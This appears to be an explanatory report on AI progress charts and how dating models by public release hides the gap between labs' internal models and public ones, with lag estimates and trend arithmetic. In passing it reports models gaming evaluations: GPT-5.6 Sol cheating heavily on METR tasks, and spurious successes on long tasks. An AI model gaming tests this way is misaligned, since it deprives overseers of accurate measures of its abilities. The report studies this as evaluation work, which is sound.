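# Separating AI capability from release decisions in trend data

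## What does a point on an AI progress chart record?

Charts of AI progress plot the measured performance of models against time. Forecasters extend the line through the highest points to estimate what later models will be able to do. Nearly all the points represent models that a company decided to release to the public, on a date and in a form it chose, so the line reflects those decisions as well as the state of the technology.

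A familiar example is the chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), researchers typically choose benchmarks as a shared basis for comparing models. In the table behind one version of the chart, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's model o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51, and the date 16 April 2025. The models that set records in that table are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line through their scores rises by 14 points a year.

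The date is the day OpenAI released o3, but the model existed before then. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, added o3 to a second well-known chart, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on the same day. METR says a typical evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so OpenAI almost certainly had a working o3, and had given METR access to it, some time before the date on either chart.

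### From training to a plotted point

Training a model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Once the lab stops adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), the capability exists, even if no one outside the lab knows about it.

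From here on, the company decides what to do with the model. It can first use the model internally. This stage may matter a good deal because AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Internal use leaves little public trace, and Anthropic concedes at the start of the same document that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

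The company then chooses when to announce the model and what to disclose about it. Commercial caution affects these choices. When OpenAI published some of its internal measurements in November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to some hesitation because competitors would get a clearer picture of where the company stood.

A company makes several choices when it releases a model. It can offer an API model, which outsiders query over the internet but cannot download, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. An open-weight release cannot be undone. OpenAI noted that once its open-weight gpt-oss models are out, it can neither add safeguards against determined attackers nor revoke access. A lab therefore has reason to treat the two kinds of release differently. The company also sets the price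 and decides which version to ship first. OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, while Epoch's table lists the full o1 with a date of 17 December 2024 and a score six points above o1-mini's.

Even a released model has no point on the chart until someone tests it. METR's staff, for example, first connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its successive steps. They test scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fix spurious failures, then run the model six times independently on each task of a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for runs where the model gamed the scoring, and check whether it had a large enough budget of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and computation to draw out a model's best performance, and two competent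 evaluators can make different choices about which to use.

One of those choices is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses to answer. The company decides which settings to offer and what to charge for each. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and hosting providers, as long as the versions share a name and a release day. An ECI point therefore combines a model's best results, which may come from different settings. A later section covers how much effort affects the scores.

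Some models reach this last stage late or never. Epoch AI's table of ECI trends dates Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, but METR didn't add the model until 3 February 2026, eleven weeks later. By contrast, METR (2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its November release and could post a figure that same month. In August 2026, METR's page had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. Epoch requires at least four benchmark scores per model. When Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic's Mythos model broke the earlier trend, Epoch had published no official score for it, and only outside estimates were available.

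METR's publication rule also ties the chart to release. METR tests models that are not public, but it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and it can stand behind the estimate. METR may therefore have an estimate for a stronger model than any on the chart.

### Four dates for one model

A point's horizontal position could refer to any of four events.

| Date | Event | Who normally knows it | What a chart dated this way would trace |
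|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | The lab stops changing the model's parameters | The lab | When the capability came into existence |
| First internal use | Staff start working with the model | The lab | When the capability began to affect the lab's own work |
| Announcement | The lab tells the public about the model | Everyone | When outsiders learned of the capability |
| Release | Outsiders can query or download the model | Everyone | When outsiders could use the capability |

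The release lag is the time between a model becoming usable inside its lab and becoming available to outsiders, roughly from the second date to the fourth. The first date is less precise than it looks, because a lab can resume training on a finished model and release the result under a new name.

Public charts almost always use the release date because outsiders can look it up. The test date doesn't affect a point's horizontal position, so Gemini 3 Pro's late result belongs at November, like its ECI score. If an evaluator tests a model months after release with a better scaffold than anyone had on release day, the chart shows a performance at the release date that nobody could have obtained then. This effect runs in the opposite direction from the release lag.

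A single axis can also mix these conventions. The chart that Pachocki published shows OpenAI's own measurements of its models, including one it had not released. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) labels the chart's horizontal axis "release or evaluation date". METR staff fitted a trend to the same data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which shows the unreleased model as a hollow square and leaves it out of the fit.

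### How the ECI turns scores into one number

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted a scale that outlasts any one test. Individual benchmarks go stale within months or a few years, because good models all approach 100%, and two models often have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues borrowed a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

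score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope governs how fast the score changes around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 150 − 145.4 = 4.6. On ARC-AGI the exponent is 0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML it is 0.08 × 4.6 ≈ 0.37, which gives 59%.

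In practice, analysts use the equation in reverse, to estimate capability from scores. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI, taken alone, gives a model an ECI of about 149.9. If a weaker setting or a cheaper version of the model had lowered the score to 60%, the equation would give about 147.3. The difference of 2.6 points equals roughly two months of progress at 14 points a year, so a decision about what to offer or test appears as a difference in time.

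The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Only differences between C and D matter, so Epoch anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each model gets a single capability value, even though its scores may vary widely between benchmarks. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at medium effort, with an ECI of 141.96, scores 78% on a mock version of a US school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

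The fit that produces the scores does not use release dates. Whoever draws the chart adds them later, so a forecaster who learned when each model actually finished training could redraw the trend line without recomputing any scores.

The vertical position also has weaknesses. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's abilities, and they found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A model's score can change when new data are added, even if its own results stay the same. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results or tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch uses its own evaluations and independent leaderboards to limit selective reporting. Its staff also prioritize frontier models, so smaller models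 have less complete records.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's measure has a more tangible unit, the time a human expert takes to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model's own running time is different, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

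Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. The longest take around 30 hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed sessions, to establish how long each one takes. Then the models tried them, and for each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the ECI, to its successes and failures. The role of difficulty passes to human time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies, the fit uses the logarithm of that time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight:

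probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models when the paper appeared in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6. A model with those values would succeed on 80% of ten-minute tasks, about 35% of tasks that take a person 100 minutes, and about one in eight tasks that take a full working day. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure that David Rein, a co-author of the paper, later explained on the podcast AXRP (2026).

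The curve hides variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The top of the chart is also less reliable than the middle. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and since May its page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities as getting harder to measure. That update, too, relies on evaluations of public models.

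### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data, so lower is better. At each position, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, then averages these values over the whole text. For example, if a model gave the correct tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its losses would be 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04.

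Loss can be measured as soon as pretraining ends, before the company has decided anything about versions, prices or effort settings. However, it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it also depends on a lab's training data and how the lab splits text into tokens, so losses from different labs are hard to compare. Labs rarely publish loss, and the few curves that exist are discussed later.

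### The capability frontier and the public frontier

The capability frontier is the best performance that any trained model can reach at a given date, released or not. The public frontier is the best performance among models that outsiders can use at that date. Many forecasters want to know the capability frontier. A chart built from evaluations shows only the best score among released models that have been tested, at the settings the evaluator used, so it covers less than even the public frontier.

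With perfect measurement, the charted line could never lie above the public frontier, and the public frontier could never lie above the capability frontier. In practice, weak elicitation lowers scores and tuning to popular benchmarks raises them, so a charted score may exceed the ability it is supposed to represent. The usual vocabulary obscures the difference between the two frontiers. Ho and colleagues, for instance, use "capabilities frontier" for the models that were the best available at release, which is the public frontier.

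Suppose that every record-setting model spends three months inside its lab before release, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year. On any given day, the capability frontier would then be 3.5 points above the public one. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, so the best unreleased model would manage tasks about 1.6 times as long as the best public model could.

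Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is good evidence that the two measure much the same ability. But the agreement gives a forecaster no information about models missing from both charts, and both charts plot their models at the same release dates. The two measures are also not fully independent, since METR's time horizons are now one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks.

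For some questions, the public frontier is the right target and needs no correction. How much work companies will hand to AI next year depends on which models they can buy and what those models cost. Misuse by outsiders also depends on the public frontier, as long as nobody steals or leaks an unreleased model. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up the labs' own research need the capability frontier, because staff can use a model as soon as it works. Rules meant to apply before release need it too. To predict when the public will have some ability, a forecaster can either extend the public trend or estimate when a lab will first have the ability and add the release lag.

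## How far ahead are the models that labs have not released?

Labs seldom publish the date a model became usable inside the company. Outsiders know about release lag only from a handful of disclosures, in which it ranges from a few weeks to about seven months.

Among models with well-established dates, GPT-4 had the longest gap between the end of training and release. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the model's system card (a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks), and released it on 14 March 2023.

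In late January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. That puts the training between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the model on 20 June 2024, so the lag was two to five months. If Amodei meant the upgraded Sonnet released in October 2024, the lag was six to nine months, though Anthropic may have trained the model further before that release.

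Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, and selected partner organisations got access on 7 April. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the general public got a successor, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as an update of Mythos Preview. Fable 5's release came fifteen weeks after staff first got Mythos Preview, but the lag between Fable 5's own first internal use and its release was presumably shorter.

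For several OpenAI models, outsiders know only the minimum time the model existed before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both produced with OpenAI's cooperation and dated the day OpenAI released the model. As with o3, METR needed time for testing, so each model had existed for at least one to two weeks by then.

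In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) noted in late August that the public would not get the model for months. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result two days after OpenAI. On 1 August it gave subscribers a faster, weaker variant of its model and gave a small group of mathematicians the full version.

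The newest evidence comes from Kaplan's December 2026 charts, which include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November. Anthropic had released none of them by 5 December, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the lab | Access for outsiders | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
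| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Late January to late April 2024, training | 20 June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | 19 July 2025, announcement of the result | Not by 28 August 2025 | More than 5 weeks |
| Google DeepMind's olympiad model | 21 July 2025, announcement of the result | 1 August 2025, weaker variant | At least 11 days |
| GPT-5 | Before METR's evaluation | 7 August 2025 | At least 1 to 2 weeks |
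| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Before METR's evaluation | 19 November 2025 | At least 1 to 2 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, first internal use | 7 April 2026, partners only | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24 February 2026, first internal use of its predecessor | 9 June 2026 | At most about 15 weeks, if work on it followed Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic's August internal model | August 2026 | Not by 5 December 2026 | More than 3 months |

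These intervals don't all start at the same event. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 marks the end of training, whereas Anthropic's date for Mythos Preview marks the first use of an early version. The six-week interval for Mythos Preview might be shorter if it were counted from the end of training.

The sample also leans towards unusual models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the dates for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview while describing their safety work, and labs publish no such account of a quick, uneventful release. But an average over released models misses the most extreme cases, because a model that never comes out has no completed lag.

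### METR's comparison of internal and public models

A forecaster can't tell from dates alone how much stronger the unreleased models are. METR measured this in early 2026 for its first Frontier Risk Report, published that May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and described how their staff used them. METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

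Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on METR's work, gives the resulting time horizons for the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

| Success rate | Public frontier | Internal frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 12 hours (interval 5 to 61 hours) | Probably 16 hours or more |
| 80% | About 1.5 hours (interval 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) | Probably 3 to 4 hours |

At the 50% level, the comparison barely distinguishes the two groups, because the public interval of 5 to 61 hours includes the internal estimate. Metavert gives no interval for the internal frontier as a whole, but METR published one for an early version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* puts that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which lies entirely inside the public interval.

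The range is wide because METR's suite has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs enough shorter tasks, where the model mostly succeeds, and enough longer ones, where it mostly fails. Above 16 hours, the fitted curve depends on those five tasks, so one or two different results could move the estimate by many hours. "16 hours or more" therefore reflects the test's upper limit, and the internal models could have been far ahead of the public ones without the 50% figure showing it.

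Even METR's processing choices affect estimates at this range. METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the longest of any public model at the time, then revised it to 12 hours after correcting a statistical mistake. That correction is more than half the four-hour difference between the public and internal figures.

The 80% horizons are more informative because they fall at lengths where METR has many more tasks. By this measure, the internal frontier's horizon was 2 to 2.7 times as long as the public one's. Metavert puts METR's current estimate of the doubling time at 129 days, and METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. At that pace, the internal lead was equivalent to roughly four to six months of progress. The uncertainty is still large. Metavert lists an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the early Mythos Preview, with an interval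 of 1.6 to 6.7 hours, the lower end of which overlaps with the public figure.

Which public model is best also depends on the success rate used. Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was 70 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A forecaster who compared Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's previous model would overstate its lead over public models at 80%.

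Other evidence from the same exercise suggests that the time horizon understates the internal models' ability. METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a challenge required strategic judgement. However, some of the apparent ability on long tasks was spurious, since METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs originally counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

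METR has since run a second exercise, from August to October 2026, but the comparison may be difficult to repeat in the same units. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its estimated 50% time horizon ranged from 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither estimate.

### Why labs hold models back

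Safety testing accounts for part of nearly every lag. OpenAI said it spent the months before GPT-4's release evaluating the model, attacking it to find weaknesses, and improving it. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for evaluations that had previously taken months. Testing alone now seems to explain a lag of weeks, unless it finds a problem the company needs to fix.

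Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview before letting its own staff use it widely. Early signs in training suggested that the model was very capable, so the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. The release lag starts after this review and so doesn't include that day.

Dangerous skills can delay a release for much longer. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for this reason, it offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require this restriction. The general release of Fable 5 came nine weeks after these organisations got access to Mythos Preview.

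The release lag for a single model can differ by skill. Customers got the coding ability of the Mythos class in June, but its full cybersecurity ability still has no general release date. Fable 5 came with restrictions on security, biology and chemistry, among other subjects, and its later version has similar safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that many flagged queries go to less capable models, and that security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access.

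Governments can interrupt access too. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the United States placed export controls on it and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July. For those 19 days, outsiders could use only weaker models. A chart of record scores doesn't show this, because a record stays on the chart after the model becomes unavailable.

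Labs keep some models internal because they lack the computing capacity to serve them to customers. A few thousand employees need far fewer chips than hundreds of millions of customers, so a lab can use a model internally long before it could sell it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025, a week after GPT-5's launch, that the company had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. His remark is good evidence that such models existed but poor evidence of how much better they were, because he gave no scores and was defending both a badly received launch and plans for huge data-centre spending.

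The length of a capacity delay depends on how quickly the lab gets more chips or makes the model cheaper to run. The delay can be short. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, subscribers on the cheaper plan waited about a week because, Altman said, the company had run out of graphics chips. If no plausible price would cover the cost of running a model, the lab may never sell it and may instead release a smaller model with much of the same ability.

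Competitive secrecy is harder to date. Delaney and Acharya argue that a lab has little reason to sell rivals a tool that would speed up their research. The documented cases mostly involve withholding information rather than models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. No case in the table clearly shows a company keeping a finished model to itself for competitive advantage, but a lab with that motive would be unlikely to disclose it.

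A model in internal use may not be finished, because staff can use an early version while post-training, the work that follows pretraining, continues. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested both an early and a final version of Mythos Preview and found a substantial gap between their abilities.

If a forecaster corrected a trend line by moving Mythos Preview's final scores back from 7 April to 24 February, the day internal use began, the line would show abilities that the early version did not yet have. METR's 16-hour figure comes from an early version, so it may understate what the finished model could do. Over a lag of several months, the unreleased model keeps improving, so only part of the delay is a company holding back a capability it already has.

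### The same lag can hide more progress

How much ability a release lag hides depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons double every D days and a lab holds its best model for L days, then the best internal horizon exceeds the best public one by a factor of

gap = 2^(L / D)

When Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025, METR's estimate of the doubling time was about seven months. At that pace, a lag of three months corresponds to a horizon about 1.3 times as long. At the current estimate of 129 days, the same three months correspond to a factor of 1.6, or anywhere from 1.5 to 1.8 given the interval around METR's estimate. Applied to lags from the table, the two rates give these results:

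| Release lag | Gap if horizons double every 7 months | Gap if horizons double every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Mythos Preview, to partners) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 15 weeks (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 2.0 times | 3.1 times |

At the faster pace, a 15-week release lag leaves the public almost as far behind as GPT-4's seven-month lag would have at the slower pace, so a company could halve its lag without narrowing the gap much.

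Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score also sped up, by 90% in April 2024, so a fixed lag has covered nearly twice as many points since then. The largest change is in pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, so the fall over three months is now roughly seven times as large. Loss is a different scale from ability on tasks, so this does not imply a sevenfold gap in usefulness.

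The formula assumes smooth progress, but labs produce models one at a time, and some are much larger steps than others. *Over eight months of progress in two* reads scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's graph of the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's models had previously gained about 15.5 points a year, which is less than two points every six weeks. Yet during the six weeks before partners got access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic was developing and using it, and the finished model scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic was selling.

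At the old rate, those eight points represent about six months of progress, which roughly agrees with the lead of four to six months implied by METR's 80% horizons. The two estimates probably aren't independent, since Mythos Preview was likely among the internal models METR tested. Still, both suggest that in March 2026 the strongest unreleased model's lead was much longer than the few weeks it had been in internal use. The lead would be smaller in an ordinary month, with no unusually large improvement awaiting release.

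### Is the gap widening?

Delaney and Acharya expect the gap between internal and released models to grow. They argue that as internal models become able to do the work of engineers and researchers, each one becomes more valuable to the lab that owns it, because the lab uses it to build the next model faster. This gives the lab a growing incentive not to sell it. They think some important systems may never reach the public.

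The opposing argument is that competition discourages delay, because a lab that waits gives up revenue and risks looking behind if a rival releases first. The drop in OpenAI's testing time from months to days fits this account, as does the difference between GPT-4's seven months and the two to five months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The table does not support a steady increase or decrease in the lag. GPT-4 has the longest completed lag, but it is the oldest case and its lag is measured from the end of training. The lower limits for OpenAI's 2025 models fit a lag of either two weeks or six months. Mythos Preview suggests that delays grew again in 2026, though not for the reason Delaney and Acharya emphasise. Anthropic kept it from the public mainly because of how outsiders might use its hacking capabilities, and offered a successor to the public once it had built safeguards.

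METR judged that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). But faster research widens the gap in months between unreleased and released models only if the company also delays its releases, and Anthropic has continued to sell new models, including Fable 5.2.

Competition also limits how far a single company's unreleased model can stay ahead of released ones, because a rival may release a model that closes most of the gap. This seems to have happened, at least for hacking, in the spring of 2026. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, did slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos Preview in simulated attacks on corporate networks. A forecaster who measured the gap by Anthropic's delay alone would have missed this. But if all the leading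 labs held back similar models for the same reason, no rival's release would close the gap.

The three internal models that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 don't settle the question either. According to 凤凰网, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, but it was at most five weeks old, and any active lab has a stronger model in preparation. The August model had gone unreleased for more than three months, but it may be an experiment that Anthropic never meant to sell, or later models may have surpassed it. In either case, its age wouldn't mean that the public was falling further behind.

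The evidence so far shows no clear trend in the lag in months, but the gap in capability has probably widened because AI now improves more in the same amount of time. Delaney and Acharya's stronger prediction would gain support if several labs held back, for longer than GPT-4's seven months, models that were clearly better than anything on sale, even though they already had the safeguards and chips to release them.

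## Can delayed release change the measured rate of progress?

If progress is steady, a constant release lag lowers the public frontier but leaves its slope unchanged. The slope changes only when the lag grows or shrinks.

To see why, let C(t) be the capability frontier at time t, on a scale such as the ECI, and let L(t) be the release lag of the best public model at that time. The public has today what the labs had L(t) ago, so the public frontier is

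P(t) = C(t − L(t))

Suppose the capability frontier rises in a straight line with slope b, so that C(t) = a + bt. The public frontier is then a + b(t − L(t)), and its slope is

slope of the public frontier = b × (1 − L′)

L′ is the rate at which the lag changes, in months of lag per calendar month. If the lag is constant, L′ is zero and the two lines are parallel, with the public line lower by b × L.

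If the lag grows steadily from three months to nine over two years, L′ is 6/24, or 0.25, and the public frontier rises at 75% of the true rate. At 14 ECI points a year, the capability frontier gains 28 points in that time. The public frontier starts 3.5 points behind and finishes 10.5 points behind, so it gains 21.

If the lag instead falls from nine months to three within one year, L′ is −0.5 and the public frontier rises at 150% of the true rate. The capability frontier gains 14 points and the public frontier again gains 21, because outsiders get a year of new progress plus six months of backlog.

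The same factor applies to time horizons, because their logarithm rises in a straight line. If horizons inside the labs double every 4 months and the lag grows as in the first example, public horizons appear to double every 4 / 0.75 ≈ 5.3 months. Over two more years, horizons would grow 64-fold at the true rate and about 23-fold at the apparent rate.

Over a window of T months, only the total change in the lag matters. The apparent slope is the true slope times 1 − (change in lag / T), so a short window exaggerates the effect:

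| Change in lag | Over 6 months | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 6 months | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Grows by 3 months | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Shrinks by 3 months | 150% | 125% | 113% |
| Shrinks by 6 months | 200% | 150% | 125% |

Changes in release lag can hide more progress than they can falsely add. A lag can't fall below zero, so a shrinking lag can add no more months of apparent progress than its original length. GPT-4's seven-month lag, the longest completed lag on record, could add at most seven months of spurious progress, and only once. But a growing lag can hide progress without limit. If the labs stopped releasing better models, the trend in public models would go flat while the capability frontier kept rising.

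A constant lag distorts the measured rate of progress when progress speeds up. Suppose the pace of progress inside the labs doubles on 1 October and the lag stays at three months. The trend in public releases keeps its old slope until January, then steepens. The twelve months from October therefore include three months at the old pace and nine at the new one, so the average public pace is 1.75 times the old one instead of 2. Release data thus tend to understate a recent acceleration.

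### Bunched releases

Labs release models one at a time, so the lag grows by a day each day and falls when a new record-setting model comes out. The chart therefore usually rises in small, fairly regular steps. But if a lab holds back its progress and releases it all at once, the chart shows a jump.

A lab might gain 3.5 points every three months and normally release a new model each quarter. If it withholds two models in a row and releases the next one on schedule, the public record stays flat for six months, then rises by 10.5 points in the third quarter. A forecaster who looks only at the last three months estimates 42 points a year, three times the true rate. A six-month window gives 21, and only the full nine months give the correct 14.

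Anthropic's estimates for Mythos Preview depend heavily on the choice of window. According to the notes on its system card in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company splits its AECI trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Splitting at Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gives a rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. Splitting at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, gives a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The higher ratio mostly reflects one large step in a very short window.

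A burst of releases can also mislead a forecaster even when developers haven't saved them up. If each new record counts as one data point, a period with many releases gets more weight in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by drawing a straight line between successive records and taking a value for every day. In the example above, that line would rise at the correct 14 points a year. Epoch's main conclusion, that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, held with and without this interpolation, so release frequency probably doesn't explain the acceleration. But interpolation doesn't correct for a changing lag, because the records at both ends of each line are still dated by release.

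### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most important test of these ideas so far because it combined released and unreleased models in one trend. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR had far more access than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, together putting in the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. The evaluators relied on benchmark scores from Anthropic and, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly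 Redacted*, didn't run the unreleased models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. This range is a loose judgement based partly on non-public evidence, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents it as a confidence interval. METR's team was not unanimous about the judgement.

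METR estimated that AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models in the fit. Brinsa reports that when METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

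The assumption matters because models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. When a model goes from 90% to 95% on a test, the size of the improvement depends on how hard the remaining tasks are, and few results are available to measure that. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were already too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain. A forecaster should therefore treat 1.9 as the middle of a wide range whose lower end implies hardly any acceleration.

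METR says it found other evidence most informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

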